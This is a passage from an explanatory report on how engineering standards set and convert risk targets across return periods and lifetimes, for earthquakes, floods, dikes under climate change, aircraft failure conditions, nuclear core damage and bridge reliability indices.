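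The cap near active faults remained after the change. A fault that produces a large earthquake every 250 years produces ten in 2,500 years, so the 2,500-year shaking at a nearby site is roughly the strongest of the ten. Engineers in the 1990s considered that level excessive. The cap limits the mapped level to shaking that has a 16% chance of being exceeded in a large earthquake on the fault. Because these earthquakes are frequent, buildings there have a higher chance of collapse over 50 years.

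Luco, Liu and Rukstales (2017), in *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion*, calculated how much higher the chance of collapse is where the cap applies, which is where between 11 and 12 million people live. The chance is typically 2% to 3% in 50 years and reaches 9.5% along parts of the San Andreas Fault, where the mapped shaking has a return period as short as 181 years. They suggested replacing the cap with an explicit target that rises with the hazard, from 1% to about 3%.

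The council's committee declined to specify higher risk targets near active faults. It preferred to leave the risk there as "an essentially uncontrolled outcome of a magnitude selection process", where the process is choosing which earthquake to use for the cap. This spares the committee from defending a 3% target in public, but it leaves some sites with a risk three times higher that nobody explicitly chose. The alternative also had a drawback, since it would have lowered the mapped shaking around New Madrid by 20% to 40% and raised the chance of collapse there above 1%.

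The committee also considered a single target of 1.5% for the whole country, which would have made the cap unnecessary. *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (Stewart, Luco and colleagues, 2020) describes both proposals and reports that neither was adopted. The committee feared that the 1.5% target could lead to large numbers of buildings collapsing at once in some cities. The target would have reduced the mapped shaking to a level with a return period of about 1,200 years. If the earthquake that dominates the hazard in Charleston or New York occurred, the shaking there would have had around a 50% chance of exceeding that level for short, stiff buildings.

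A collapse probability for one building does not show how likely many buildings are to collapse at once. If each of a city's 10,000 buildings has a 1% chance of collapse over 50 years, the expected number of collapses in that time is 100, whether they happen two a year or all in one morning. Earthquakes make buildings collapse together, which is far harder for a city's hospitals and rescuers to cope with. A limit on mass collapse would have to apply to the city as a whole.

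Elsewhere, buildings miss the target because knowledge of the hazard has changed. Seattle lies on a deep basin of sediment that amplifies slow shaking, but the maps in ASCE 7-16 left out this effect. In *Design Strategies to Achieve Target Collapse Risks for RC-Wall Buildings in Sedimentary Basins*, Marafi, Makdisi and colleagues designed six concrete-wall buildings of 4 to 24 storeys to that standard's minimum requirements. They simulated each building's response to 100 ground motions at each of five return periods, from 100 to 4,975 years.

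The average chance of collapse in 50 years was 0.5% under the hazard model behind the ASCE 7-16 maps and 1.3% under a 2018 model that included the basin. Both figures leave out uncertainty about materials, design and the simulation itself. Including it raised the average under the 2018 model to 2.1%, about twice the target. The average rose further to 2.8% when the researchers used detailed simulations of a magnitude 9 earthquake on the offshore Cascadia fault. Designing for 25% more force reduced the 2.1% to 0.9%.

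The result also depends on what counts as a collapse. At least 73% of the calculated risk came from columns punching through the floor slabs. Marafi and colleagues counted every such failure as a collapse because they could not model whether the slab's steel would still hold it up.

Buildings in other places may miss the target because the standard fragility curve does not suit the local earthquakes. Liel, Luco and colleagues (2015) warn in *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* that the curve may understate the danger from earthquakes where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, and from the strong pulses of motion close to a fault. In both cases, a map could give the correct chance of every level of shaking but the wrong chance of collapse.

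## The 100-year flood and rising seas

American flood policy has long relied on a single return period of 100 years. The National Flood Insurance Program, which insures homes in flood-prone areas, uses the 100-year flood as its benchmark, and until 2023 the ASCE 7 standard largely took its flood level from the programme. A house that floods only in a 100-year flood or worse has a 1% chance of flooding in any year and a 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage. People respond differently to these two figures, though they describe the same risk. Rising seas add a harder problem, because the annual chance of flooding changes over time and the 30-year chance can no longer be calculated from this year's chance alone.

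The hydrologist Richard Vogel, who co-wrote the handbook chapter that recommends plain odds, criticises return periods in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*. He complains, among other things, that people confuse short exposures with long ones, mistaking a 1% chance in one year for a 1% chance in a century.

Experts also make mistakes with these figures. In an article about misunderstandings of floods, Pielke correctly gives the chance of a 100-year flood as about 26% over 30 years, but then gives more than 74% over 100 years, instead of about 63%. The error may come from using the chance of getting through 30 years without such a flood, which is about 74%.

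### Experiments with longer periods

Some of the earliest evidence that stating a risk over a longer period changes people's minds comes from research on seat belts. In the 1970s few American motorists wore them, although most knew that they worked. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978) that drivers thought about one trip at a time. The researchers estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. A driver who didn't wear a belt therefore almost always arrived safely, and saved a little effort.

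The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 over 50 years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident was about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 33%.

Slovic and colleagues tested whether the larger figures would persuade people on 79 participants, mostly students, recruited through a university newspaper in Oregon. One group saw the chances for a single trip and the other saw the chances for 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 10% expected to change their seat belt use. In the 40,000-trip group, 39% expected to use seat belts more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the 40,000-trip group.

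The experiment can't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the advice, because people who saw the single-trip figures also read that seat belts were unnecessary, while those who saw the lifetime figures read that they were "quite important". It also measured only what people expected to do, and Slovic and colleagues warned that the new attitudes might not last or change anyone's behaviour.

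That explanation fits an earlier experiment, in which people managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five natural hazards with the same expected loss. Only 33% of players insured against a 0.2% chance of losing the farm, but 73% insured against a 25% chance of a small loss. If people ignore dangers below a certain probability, stating the risk over a longer period may help by raising the stated probability above that level.

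A larger test for the US transport department had less encouraging results. In *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) randomly assigned 285 people to eight groups of about 35. Five groups received a television message, a radio message or both, warning that one driver in three would suffer a serious injury over a lifetime of driving. The other three saw a seat-belt film without risk figures, a film about drunk driving, or nothing.

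They then compared how often people reported wearing seat belts before and after. In the groups that received the lifetime figures, the share reporting an increase exceeded the share reporting a decrease by 8 to 29 percentage points. The difference was 6 points for the ordinary seat-belt film and 14 for the drunk-driving film, which never mentioned seat belts but did better than either version of the radio message about lifetime risk.

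Observed seat-belt use rose dramatically during the study, but the researchers could not attribute the increase to any particular message. The lifetime figures should have changed whether people thought accidents were too unlikely to make seat belts worth the inconvenience, but the groups did not differ significantly in this belief, either immediately or a month later.

*The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) reports three studies of how fear and past experience affect people's sense of flood risk. In the first two, people given the risk of a flood over a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people given the risk for one year. However, people who perceive more danger will not necessarily pay for protection.

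Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested whether people would pay to avoid a small chance of a large loss. They cite an official estimate that only 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance. In six online experiments, participants received a large sum, usually $95, and chose between a small certain loss and a 1% chance of a much larger one. In the first experiment, they chose between losing $0.45 for sure and a 1% chance of losing $45, which have the same average loss.

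Most of the experiments had 15 rounds, and participants learned after each round whether the large loss had occurred. In the basic comparison, half the participants saw the 1% chance of a loss in one round, and half saw the 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds. The results below are from the first round, before anyone had experienced a loss.

| Experiment | Participants | Chose protection after seeing 1% | Increase after seeing 26% |
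|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58.4% | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62.2% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried into later rounds | 1,051 | 55.5% | 12.5 points |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone areas | 1,019 | 72.0% | 5.7 points |

The new wording mattered about as much as the price. In one comparison in the third experiment, a higher premium reduced purchases by about 10 points, while the 30-year figure increased them by about 13. But the effect was smallest among people who lived in flood-prone areas, the people such a message is meant to reach.

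Chaudhry and colleagues also tested whether experience would weaken the effect, because earlier research had found that people often ignore a stated probability after seeing a few rounds for themselves. Overall, the effect did not fade over the 15 rounds. But among residents of flood-prone areas, the benefit of the 26% figure fell by 7.7 points in the round right after a flood, enough to cancel it for that round.

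These experiments are better evidence of persuasion than of understanding. Participants knew they would play fewer than 25 rounds, so none faced a 26% chance. In three of the four experiments in the table, the money was reset each round and any payment depended on one random round, so 1% was the right figure. People still bought more insurance. Homeowners who stay for 30 years do face the 26% chance, so the longer period is at least relevant to them.

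The remaining experiments tested the effects of the probability and the length of the period separately. A higher probability led more people to choose protection, but a longer period made them less sensitive to differences in probability. Communicators therefore can't keep increasing concern by quoting the chance over longer periods, such as 100 or 200 years.

Direct comparisons between return periods and percentages are less favourable to the 30-year figure. Bell and Tobin (2007), in *Efficient and Effective?*, surveyed residents of a flood-prone community, inside and outside the official floodplain, about four descriptions of the same flood: a 100-year flood, a 1% chance in any year, a 26% chance in 30 years, and a map. The descriptions people understood were not necessarily the ones that persuaded them, and Bell and Tobin reported potential problems with the 26% wording. Residents preferred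 descriptions that referred to something concrete.

By contrast, Bell's doctoral dissertation, *Situating the Perception and Communication of Flood Risk* (2007), found that the 26% wording was the most effective description when understanding and persuasion were considered together. But people interpreted the probabilities in highly individual ways, and experience of flooding influenced them most. There was little evidence that those who understood the risk did more about it.

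In experiments, stating flood risk over a longer period can make people more worried and more willing to insure, but nobody has shown that it reliably helps them understand the risk better. It would be reasonable to give homeowners both the annual and the 30-year chance of a flood. The case for changing a design standard is different, because engineers can convert one figure into the other as long as the risk stays constant.

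### Return periods in a changing climate

Rootzén and Katz give an example in which flood risk changes with the climate. Suppose that water exceeds a certain level once in 100 years on average in the climate of 2015. It might do so once in 90 years in the climate of 2065, and once in 70 years in the climate of 2100. A dike in use from 2015 to 2064 then faces a different risk from an identical dike in use from 2065 to 2114. To calculate the risk, the designer needs to know which years the dike will be in use, as well as how many.

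Such changes can also have causes other than climate. Rootzén and Katz cite Vogel and colleagues (2011), who found rising peak flows in many American rivers and attributed them to a mixture of land use, water use and climate. Paving over a valley, for example, can make a 100-year flood much more common even if the rain stays the same.

Two definitions of the return period still make sense when flood risk changes over time. Olsen and colleagues (1998) defined it as the expected waiting time until water exceeds the level. Laurent and Parey (2007) defined the 100-year level as the one with one expected exceedance over the next 100 years. The two definitions give the same answer when the risk is constant but can differ when it changes.

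For example, suppose a water level has a 1% chance of being exceeded each year for the next 50 years and a 2% chance each year after that. The average wait is about 70 years, so the first definition makes this a 70-year flood. The expected number of exceedances reaches 0.5 after 50 years and 1 after 75 years, so the second definition makes it a 75-year flood. If the chance stayed at 1% forever, both definitions would give 100 years.

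A building that stands for only the first 50 years has a 39% chance of flooding in each of these cases. Changes in flood risk after year 50 affect its return period but not its chance of flooding while it stands. Rootzén and Katz object to the waiting-time definition partly because it depends on developments after the structure has gone out of use.

They also object that the average wait describes a changing risk imprecisely. The average determines the chance of a flood over any number of years only if the risk is constant. Putting the 70 years from the example into the ordinary conversion formula would give a 51% chance of a flood over 50 years instead of the correct 39%.

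The expected-number definition avoids the first problem because it counts only the years in the stated period. But it does not let the designer choose the chance of an exceedance over that period. The annual chances add up to one by definition, so the chance of at least one exceedance is always about 63%, whether the period is 50 years or 500, and however the risk changes during it. A designer who wants a 5% chance over 100 years cannot specify that as a 100-year level.

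### The Design Life Level

Rootzén and Katz propose stating the years of use and the accepted probability directly. Their Design Life Level is the water level that the biggest flood in those years has the accepted probability of exceeding. For example, "the 2015–2064 5% highest water level is 11.5 m" means there is a 1 in 20 chance that the biggest flood in those 50 years will be higher than 11.5 metres.

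The calculation uses a separate chance for each year, and the designer tries different levels until the chance over the whole period is 5%. Hintermaier and Lin later used the same calculation for hurricane winds.

Rootzén and Katz illustrate this with an imaginary dike. The highest water level each year follows a standard distribution for extremes, whose typical level and spread both grow each year by 0.2% of their starting values. The last two columns give the average wait until water first exceeds the Design Life Level, under two assumptions about what happens after the dike's 50-year design life.

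| Years of use | Accepted chance | Design Life Level | Level if the starting climate never changed | Average wait if the trend continues | Average wait if the trend stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2064 | 5% | 11.5 m | 10.9 m | 251 years | 788 years |
| 2015–2064 | 1% | 15.2 m | 14.4 m | 431 years | 3,839 years |
| 2065–2114 | 5% | 12.6 m | 10.9 m | 262 years | 1,008 years |
| 2065–2114 | 1% | 16.6 m | 14.4 m | 453 years | 5,002 years |

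A designer who ignored the trend would build for the 975-year flood in the climate of 2015. That gives a height of 10.9 m, which is 60 cm too low for 2015–2064. By the paper's formula, this dike would have about a 6.5% chance of flooding over those years instead of the intended 5%. Its chance of flooding over 2065–2114 would be about 10%.

The average waits vary far more than the heights. For the 11.5 m dike, the average wait is 251 years if the trend continues for ever and 788 years if it stops in 2064. The dike has a 95% chance of getting through its 50 years without a flood, so the average depends almost entirely on later centuries. The annual chance of a flood above 11.5 m stays at about 1 in 780 if the trend stops, but keeps rising if the trend continues.

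The chance of a flood during the dike's use is 5% under both assumptions, but the ordinary conversion formula gives about 18% for the 251-year wait and 6% for the 788-year wait. Rootzén and Katz include these waits to show how much the wait depends on assumptions about a time when the dike is no longer in use, not as realistic predictions.

A single lifetime probability doesn't show how the risk changes over that lifetime. For the 11.5 m dike, the annual chance of a flood rises from about 1 in 1,300 in 2015 to about 1 in 780 in 2064, so people living behind it at the end face nearly 70% more risk each year than those at the start. Rootzén and Katz suggest plotting the chance for each year alongside the lifetime figure. For adjustable structures, such as a dam with a variable water level, they suggest a second plot showing the level that would keep the risk the same every year.

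They also define a variant, the Minimax Design Life Level, which caps the annual chance in every year of use. The designer finds the level that has the permitted annual chance in each year, then takes the highest. For the dike, a cap of 0.1% gives 12.0 m, which is the level needed in the worst year, 2064. The 11.5 m dike would exceed this cap from about 2040.

The 12.0 m dike's annual chance of flooding is below the cap in every earlier year, so its chance of flooding over the whole 50 years is only about 4%, compared with 4.9% at a constant 0.1% a year. The cap requires half a metre more height than the 5% lifetime limit, but it keeps the risk in every year to at most 1 in 1,000. Rootzén and Katz still consider the lifetime probability the most informative single number. That is convincing for an owner who wants to know whether the dike will ever fail, but the cap is more useful for a resident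 who moves in during the last decade.

Both levels are hard to estimate from real records. Rootzén and Katz calculated them for the heaviest daily winter rainfall in Manjimup, a town in Western Australia that has been getting drier. Using 75 years of observations, they estimated that the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded during 2011–2060 was 121 mm, with a standard error of 36 mm. With the chance of exceedance capped at 0.1% in each year, the level was 125 mm, and the chance was highest in the first year.

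The choice of trend adds uncertainty that the standard error leaves out. A straight line and a curve may fit past data almost equally well but give very different forecasts. Rootzén and Katz have no general rule for handling this. They suggest testing several assumptions, planning from the start for later reinforcement, updating the estimates regularly, and accepting smaller risks where the model is especially doubtful, though they admit they don't know how much smaller.

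Rootzén and Katz mention others' argument that, given this uncertainty, engineers would do better to keep assuming a constant climate and add a safety factor. They reply that this becomes less sensible as climate trends accelerate. They also concede that choosing the right probability of failure requires weighing costs and benefits over the whole period, and that political and legal systems might prevent engineers from adopting their proposal.

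Hydrologists have continued to argue about return periods since then, with Vogel among the critics and Volpi and colleagues among the defenders. One argument for return periods is that they make change easy to describe. Vogel's earlier work compared the T-year flood in one decade with the T-year flood ten years later, and found that in many regions of the United States floods were growing by a factor of two to five or more per decade. Rootzén and Katz accept such ratios as illustrations but not as a basis for design.

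The yearly cap offers a better defence of return periods. A cap of 0.1% in every year can also be stated as protection against at least the 1,000-year flood in every year. Olsen and colleagues had mentioned a criterion of this kind in passing, with a 100-year flood. The return period here only restates the annual chance in a particular year, so it does not depend on the distant future. The designer still has to say which years the cap covers.

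### The 2023 flood supplement to ASCE 7

American building engineers have adopted something close to this. In May 2023 ASCE published a supplement that completely replaced the flood provisions of ASCE 7-22, which had changed little since 1998. Coulbourne, Cox and Mandrick (2024) explain the change in *Major Changes to ASCE 7-22 Flood Loads*. Designs for the 100-year flood had not met the standard's own reliability targets, and the two corrections engineers used did not solve the problem.

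One correction was freeboard, a fixed extra height above the 100-year flood. A foot of freeboard protects much more in some places than in others. In the FEMA slide presentation *Advancing Flood-Resilient Standards, Design, and Construction*, Ingargiola (2023) compares two floodplains. In one, the 500-year flood is only 6 inches higher than the 100-year flood, so a foot of freeboard more than covers it. In the other, the 500-year flood is 3 feet higher, so a foot of freeboard protects against floods only slightly higher than the 100-year flood.

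The other correction was a load factor of 2.0, which doubled the calculated flood force in exposed coastal areas but did not raise the assumed water level. A wall might be strong enough for twice the force, but the water could still be deeper than the designer had planned for. The old provisions also did not apply to buildings just outside the 100-year floodplain. Coulbourne and colleagues show two recently built houses there that Hurricane Michael severely damaged in 2018.

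The supplement assigns a flood return period to each risk category, as the standard already did for wind. For categories II to IV, it also extends the rules to cover the 500-year floodplain. The chances below assume a constant risk over 50 years, and the wind figures are for comparison.

| Risk category | Flood return period | Chance in 50 years | Wind return period | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
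| I | 100 years | 39% | 300 years | 15% |
| II | 500 years | 9.5% | 700 years | 6.9% |
| III | 750 years | 6.5% | 1,700 years | 2.9% |
| IV | 1,000 years | 4.9% | 3,000 years | 1.7% |

Designing an ordinary house in category II for the 500-year flood instead of the 100-year flood reduces the chance that a flood will exceed the design level over 50 years from 39% to 9.5%. The annual chance falls by a factor of five, but the lifetime chance falls by a factor of only about four, because 100-year floods are common enough that some 50-year periods have more than one. According to ASCE, barns and sheds in category I can still be designed for the 100-year flood.

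The flood return periods remain shorter than those for wind, and the gap is widest for hospitals and other essential facilities. Exceeding the design level is not the same as failure for either hazard, so this gap does not by itself mean that floods are three times as likely as wind to destroy a hospital. Coulbourne and colleagues report that structural elements now meet the reliability target for each category. Because designing for a rarer flood provides the margin, the committee could cut the load factor from 2.0 to 1.0, much as the 700-year wind had replaced the old factor of 1.6.

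Many flood maps include the 500-year flood, but few studies include the 750-year or 1,000-year level. Where the data are missing, the designer multiplies the height of the 100-year flood above mean water level by a factor. On rivers and the Gulf coast, the factors are 1.35 for the 500-year flood, 1.45 for the 750-year flood and 1.5 for the 1,000-year flood. On most other coasts, they are 1.25, 1.35 and 1.4. The factors are regional approximations, so they bring back some of the local inconsistency that the committee wanted to remove.

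For coastal sites the designer must then add the expected change in sea level relative to the land:

design flood depth = (flood level − ground level) + sea-level change

The design flood depth is the height of the 500-year flood minus the ground level, after allowing for erosion, plus the change in sea level. That change must cover the project's life or 50 years, whichever is longer. Take a house on the Atlantic coast where the 100-year flood reaches 10 feet and the ground is at 6 feet. Without local data on the 500-year flood, the designer multiplies 10 feet by 1.25 to get 12.5 feet. If the sea has been rising by a foot per century, the allowance for 50 years is half a foot. The design depth is 12.5 − 6 + 0.5, or 7 feet, compared with 4 feet for the 100-year flood at today's sea level.

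This works like Rootzén and Katz's yearly cap. The house is built with the full allowance for 50 years of sea-level rise. If the sea rises as expected and nothing else changes, the annual chance of exceeding the design flood starts below 1 in 500 and reaches 1 in 500 only in the last year. In the example, it would start at roughly 1 in 600, and the chance over the whole 50 years would be just under 9%. A designer who aimed for exactly 9.5% over the 50 years could build slightly lower and accept an annual chance above 1 in 500 towards the end.

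The protection depends on the forecast of sea level. The standard requires designers to allow for at least the historical rate of rise at the site, which, as Ingargiola notes, does not include climate projections. Designers may use higher figures, such as the low, intermediate and high projections that the US Army Corps of Engineers publishes. If the sea in the example rose by 1.5 feet in 50 years instead of half a foot, the house would by then have about a 1 in 260 chance each year of a flood above its design level, nearly twice the intended limit. This estimate interpolates between the 100-year and 500-year flood levels.

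A planned life of fifty years may also be too short. Ingargiola gives an expected service life of 61 years for homes and between about 52 and 87 years for other buildings. After fifty years, a house with only the minimum allowance for sea-level rise has none left, and any further rise pushes its annual chance of flooding above 1 in 500. Under the supplement, a longer planned life would require a larger allowance but would not change the 500-year return period.

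In the same 2023 presentation, Ingargiola described plans for a new chapter in the 2028 edition of ASCE 7 that would use climate models instead of historical records for floods, wind, snow, rain and ice. The loads would depend on the building's design life as well as its risk category. States and cities could leave the chapter out of their building codes.

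## Targets for aircraft, reactors and bridges

Limits for wind, earthquakes and floods mostly apply to one building at a time. Aviation regulators start from the total hours that all aircraft of a given type will ever fly, and convert this into a rate per flight-hour. Nuclear regulators limit the chance of an accident per reactor-year. Bridge engineers have both yearly and lifetime targets, and disagree about which protects people better.

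### From the life of a fleet to a rate per flight-hour

The US rule for large aircraft requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". Under the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It is extremely improbable if it is "not anticipated to occur" in the total operational life of all aircraft of that type.

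The FAA gives a similar phrase and a range of rates for each level of severity. The last two columns below show the expected number of events if one failure condition occurs at the highest rate in its range. Both are based on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours, or 50 million hours in all.

| Severity | What the FAA anticipates | Highest rate per flight-hour | Expected events, one aircraft | Expected events, whole fleet |
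|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | At least once in the life of each aircraft | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Major | Not in every aircraft, but several times across a number of them | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Hazardous | A few times in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in 10 million | 0.005 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | Not at all in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in a billion | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

The phrases and the numbers agree well for a fleet of this size. With 0.05 expected occurrences, a catastrophic condition that is "not anticipated" still has about a 5% chance of ever occurring. But the agreement depends on the size of the fleet. If the type sells well enough to fly 500 million hours, the same rate gives a 39% chance.

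The FAA originally had a broader aim, that no large aircraft covered by the rule should suffer such a failure. But it approves one type at a time, so each manufacturer only has to consider its own fleet. Twenty types flying 50 million hours each would total a billion hours. If a given catastrophic failure occurred at the maximum allowed rate, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the types would suffer it.

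### Where one in a billion came from

The number itself came from accident statistics. By the FAA's account, British regulators derived it in the 1960s while writing the standard for Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours, and that about 10% of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. They concluded that accidents of this kind should happen less than once in 10 million hours:

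10⁻⁶ × 10% = 10⁻⁷ per flight-hour

This was a limit on all catastrophic failure conditions together. To check it, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

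The limit of 10⁻⁷ is a risk budget, a total allowed probability of harm divided among causes, systems or periods. This division lets an engineer check the controls without knowing how likely the landing gear is to fail. But the result depends on the assumption of 100 conditions, which was never a count for a particular aircraft.

In the fleet that flies 50 million hours, each condition at the limit has a 5% chance of ever occurring. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophic events is 100 × 0.05 = 5, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. So it can be correct to say that any particular catastrophic failure is not anticipated, even though at least one of the 100 should be. To keep the chance at 5% for all 100 conditions together, regulators would have had to limit each one to about one in 100 billion flight-hours.

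Five events is a ceiling, since this assumes that every condition occurs as often as the guidance allows. The FAA warns that its figures are not goals or expectations for accident rates, and it considers the safety record of aircraft in service acceptable. But it also accepts calculated rates up to three times higher as "on the order of" one in a billion, so the ceiling is approximate.

The fleet total matters to the manufacturer and the regulator, but a passenger's risk does not depend on how many other aircraft are flying. At the combined limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, someone who flies 20 hours a year has a 2 in a million chance each year of being on board for a catastrophic system failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers rates per hour to rates per flight, arguing that the time people are exposed to a risk relates best to their lives. But a rate per hour allows six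 times as much risk on a 12-hour flight as on a 2-hour one.

### What the rate leaves out

Nobody can fly a new aircraft long enough before approval to observe a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. Two independent systems that each fail about once in 32,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

This calculation understates the risk if a failure can go unnoticed. Suppose mechanics check the backup system only every 1,000 hours. A failure between checks then goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so there is about a 1.6% chance that the backup is already broken when the main system fails. The combined rate rises to about 5 in 10 million, 500 times the limit. The FAA therefore allows manufacturers to include regular checks in their calculations, and can make those checks compulsory. The calculated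 rate then applies only as long as the airline carries them out.

The FAA also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight and show that the aircraft would survive. A calculated failure rate below one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

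Some dangers have no numerical target. The FAA does not think it feasible to calculate the probability of flight crew errors. It also exempts some evacuation equipment, because too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to estimate the chance of one.

The probabilities also depend on whether engineers have understood what could go wrong. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) attributes all modern aircraft failures to inadequate safety requirements or the analysis behind them, and none to a failure to check that the system met its requirements. Its example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor. A limit per flight-hour, however low, does not cover a hazard that the analysis has missed or misjudged.

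### Core damage frequency

Nuclear regulators use the core damage frequency, the chance per reactor-year of an accident that severely damages the core, usually because the fuel overheats. One reactor running for ten years and ten reactors running for one year both count as ten reactor-years.

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that US operators must show a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. This slightly overstates the figure's official status, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has treated it as a subsidiary goal. The NRC's fundamental goals concern health, and limit the extra risk of death for people near a plant to 0.1% of their risk from other causes. In 1996 an advisory committee recommended making the core damage goal fundamental too, but the following year NRC staff suggested postponing the decision. In a paper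 written after the 2011 accidents in Japan, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) still describes the core damage goal as subsidiary.

Core damage harms the public only if radioactive material escapes, so releases have a separate limit. Behrens and Özcan give 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for a large release. EPRI gives 10⁻⁵ for a large early release, the measure that US plants widely use alongside core damage. EPRI finds that a plant exactly at these subsidiary limits would meet the health goals with a significant margin. EPRI is a research body for the electricity industry, but its analysis relies partly on the NRC's studies of severe accidents.

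A reactor with a core damage frequency of exactly 10⁻⁴ that runs for 60 years has a lifetime probability of

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^60 ≈ 0.6%

A country with 100 such reactors accumulates 6,000 reactor-years in the same period. If the reactors are independent, the chance of at least one core damage accident is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^6,000 ≈ 45%

For 100 reactors running for 60 years at a rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is 0.6, and there is a 12% chance of two or more. That rate is equivalent to about one accident a century across the 100 reactors. Behrens and Özcan describe the French limit as stricter (they print "105", evidently meaning 10⁻⁵). That limit would reduce the chance of at least one accident over the 60 years to about 6%.

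The NRC considered the risk across a whole fleet of reactors as early as the 1970s. The summary of its Reactor Safety Study has a section on the chance of a meltdown in the year 2000 if 1,000 reactors were operating. At 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, that chance would be about 10%.

The limit applies to each reactor because a regulator licenses one plant at a time and each operator controls only its own plants. It also gives people near a plant the same protection however many others the country builds. But it doesn't limit the total risk across the country. A government that wanted to keep the chance of any core damage accident below 5% over 60 years would have to hold each of its 100 reactors to about 1 in 120,000 a year. If it then built 100 more, it would have to halve the limit for every reactor, including those already running.

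The 45% also depends on the reactors failing independently. In 2011 a single tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Shared causes like this make accidents cluster, as floods sometimes do. For the same accident rate per reactor, clustering lowers the chance of at least one accident.

Even a one-year average can hide a short period of high risk. The 1996 committee also asked the NRC's staff to consider temporary changes in risk, such as those when equipment is out of service. Suppose a reactor's rate is 5 in 100,000 a year, but 20 times higher during the one week when a backup generator is under repair. The chance for the whole year is about 7 in 100,000, which is within the limit of 10 in 100,000, but the rate during that week is ten times the limit.

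### The reliability index

Structural engineers rarely write such small probabilities directly. They use the reliability index β, which also appears in the wind standard's targets. Suppose that a beam's strength averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, and its load averages 60 with a standard deviation of 5. The margin between them averages 40, and its standard deviation is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2. Dividing 40 by 11.2 gives a β of about 3.6. If the margin follows a normal distribution, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is about 1 in 5,800. In general,

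β = −Φ⁻¹(P)

where P is the probability of failure and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The European standard EN 1990 lists two reliability indices for each class of structure, one for a one-year period and one for a 50-year period. *Reliability Required for Heritage Structures* (Holický, 2017) gives the values and examples below, and the formula gives the probabilities.

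| Examples | β for 1 year | Chance of failure | β for 50 years | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm buildings | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Homes and offices | 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 | 3.8 | 1 in 13,800 |
| Bridges and public buildings | 5.2 | 1 in 10 million | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 |

To convert between the annual and 50-year indices, an engineer has to turn the index into a probability first, because the indices don't add or multiply over time. For homes and offices, β = 4.7 gives an annual failure probability of 0.0000013. The probability over 50 years is 1 − (1 − 0.0000013)^50, or about 0.000065, which corresponds to a β of about 3.8. The other two rows match only roughly.

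US bridge design uses a β of 3.5 over 75 years, which means a 1 in 4,300 chance of failure over the whole period. That is about 1 in 320,000 a year, or an annual β of about 4.5. The lifetime probability is 27 times the European target for bridges, but the annual probability is only 18 times as high because the American period is longer. These ratios compare stated targets rather than real bridges, since each code has its own assumptions about loads and strengths.

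The conversion assumes that the years are independent, and engineers disagree about how reasonable this is. Holický treats 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50 years as the same level of reliability. He accepts independence where failure depends mainly on things that vary over time, such as weather, traffic and accidents. *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts* (de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars, 2023) calls the assumption unrealistic for a structure's strength and its own weight, which carry over from year to year, as when a bridge is built with weak concrete.

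This changes when failures happen. If an unusually weak bridge is going to collapse under ordinary traffic, it will probably do so early. The bridges that survive are stronger on average, so their chance of failure falls over time. De Vries and colleagues calculated the effect for bridges with a 50-metre span, designed to have a β of exactly 3.8 over 50 years:

| Bridge | Lowest β in any year | Chance of failure in that year | When it occurs |
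|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, mostly carrying its own weight | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 | First year |
| Steel, mostly carrying traffic | 4.6 | 1 in 470,000 | First year |
| Steel, weakened by metal fatigue | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 | Last year |

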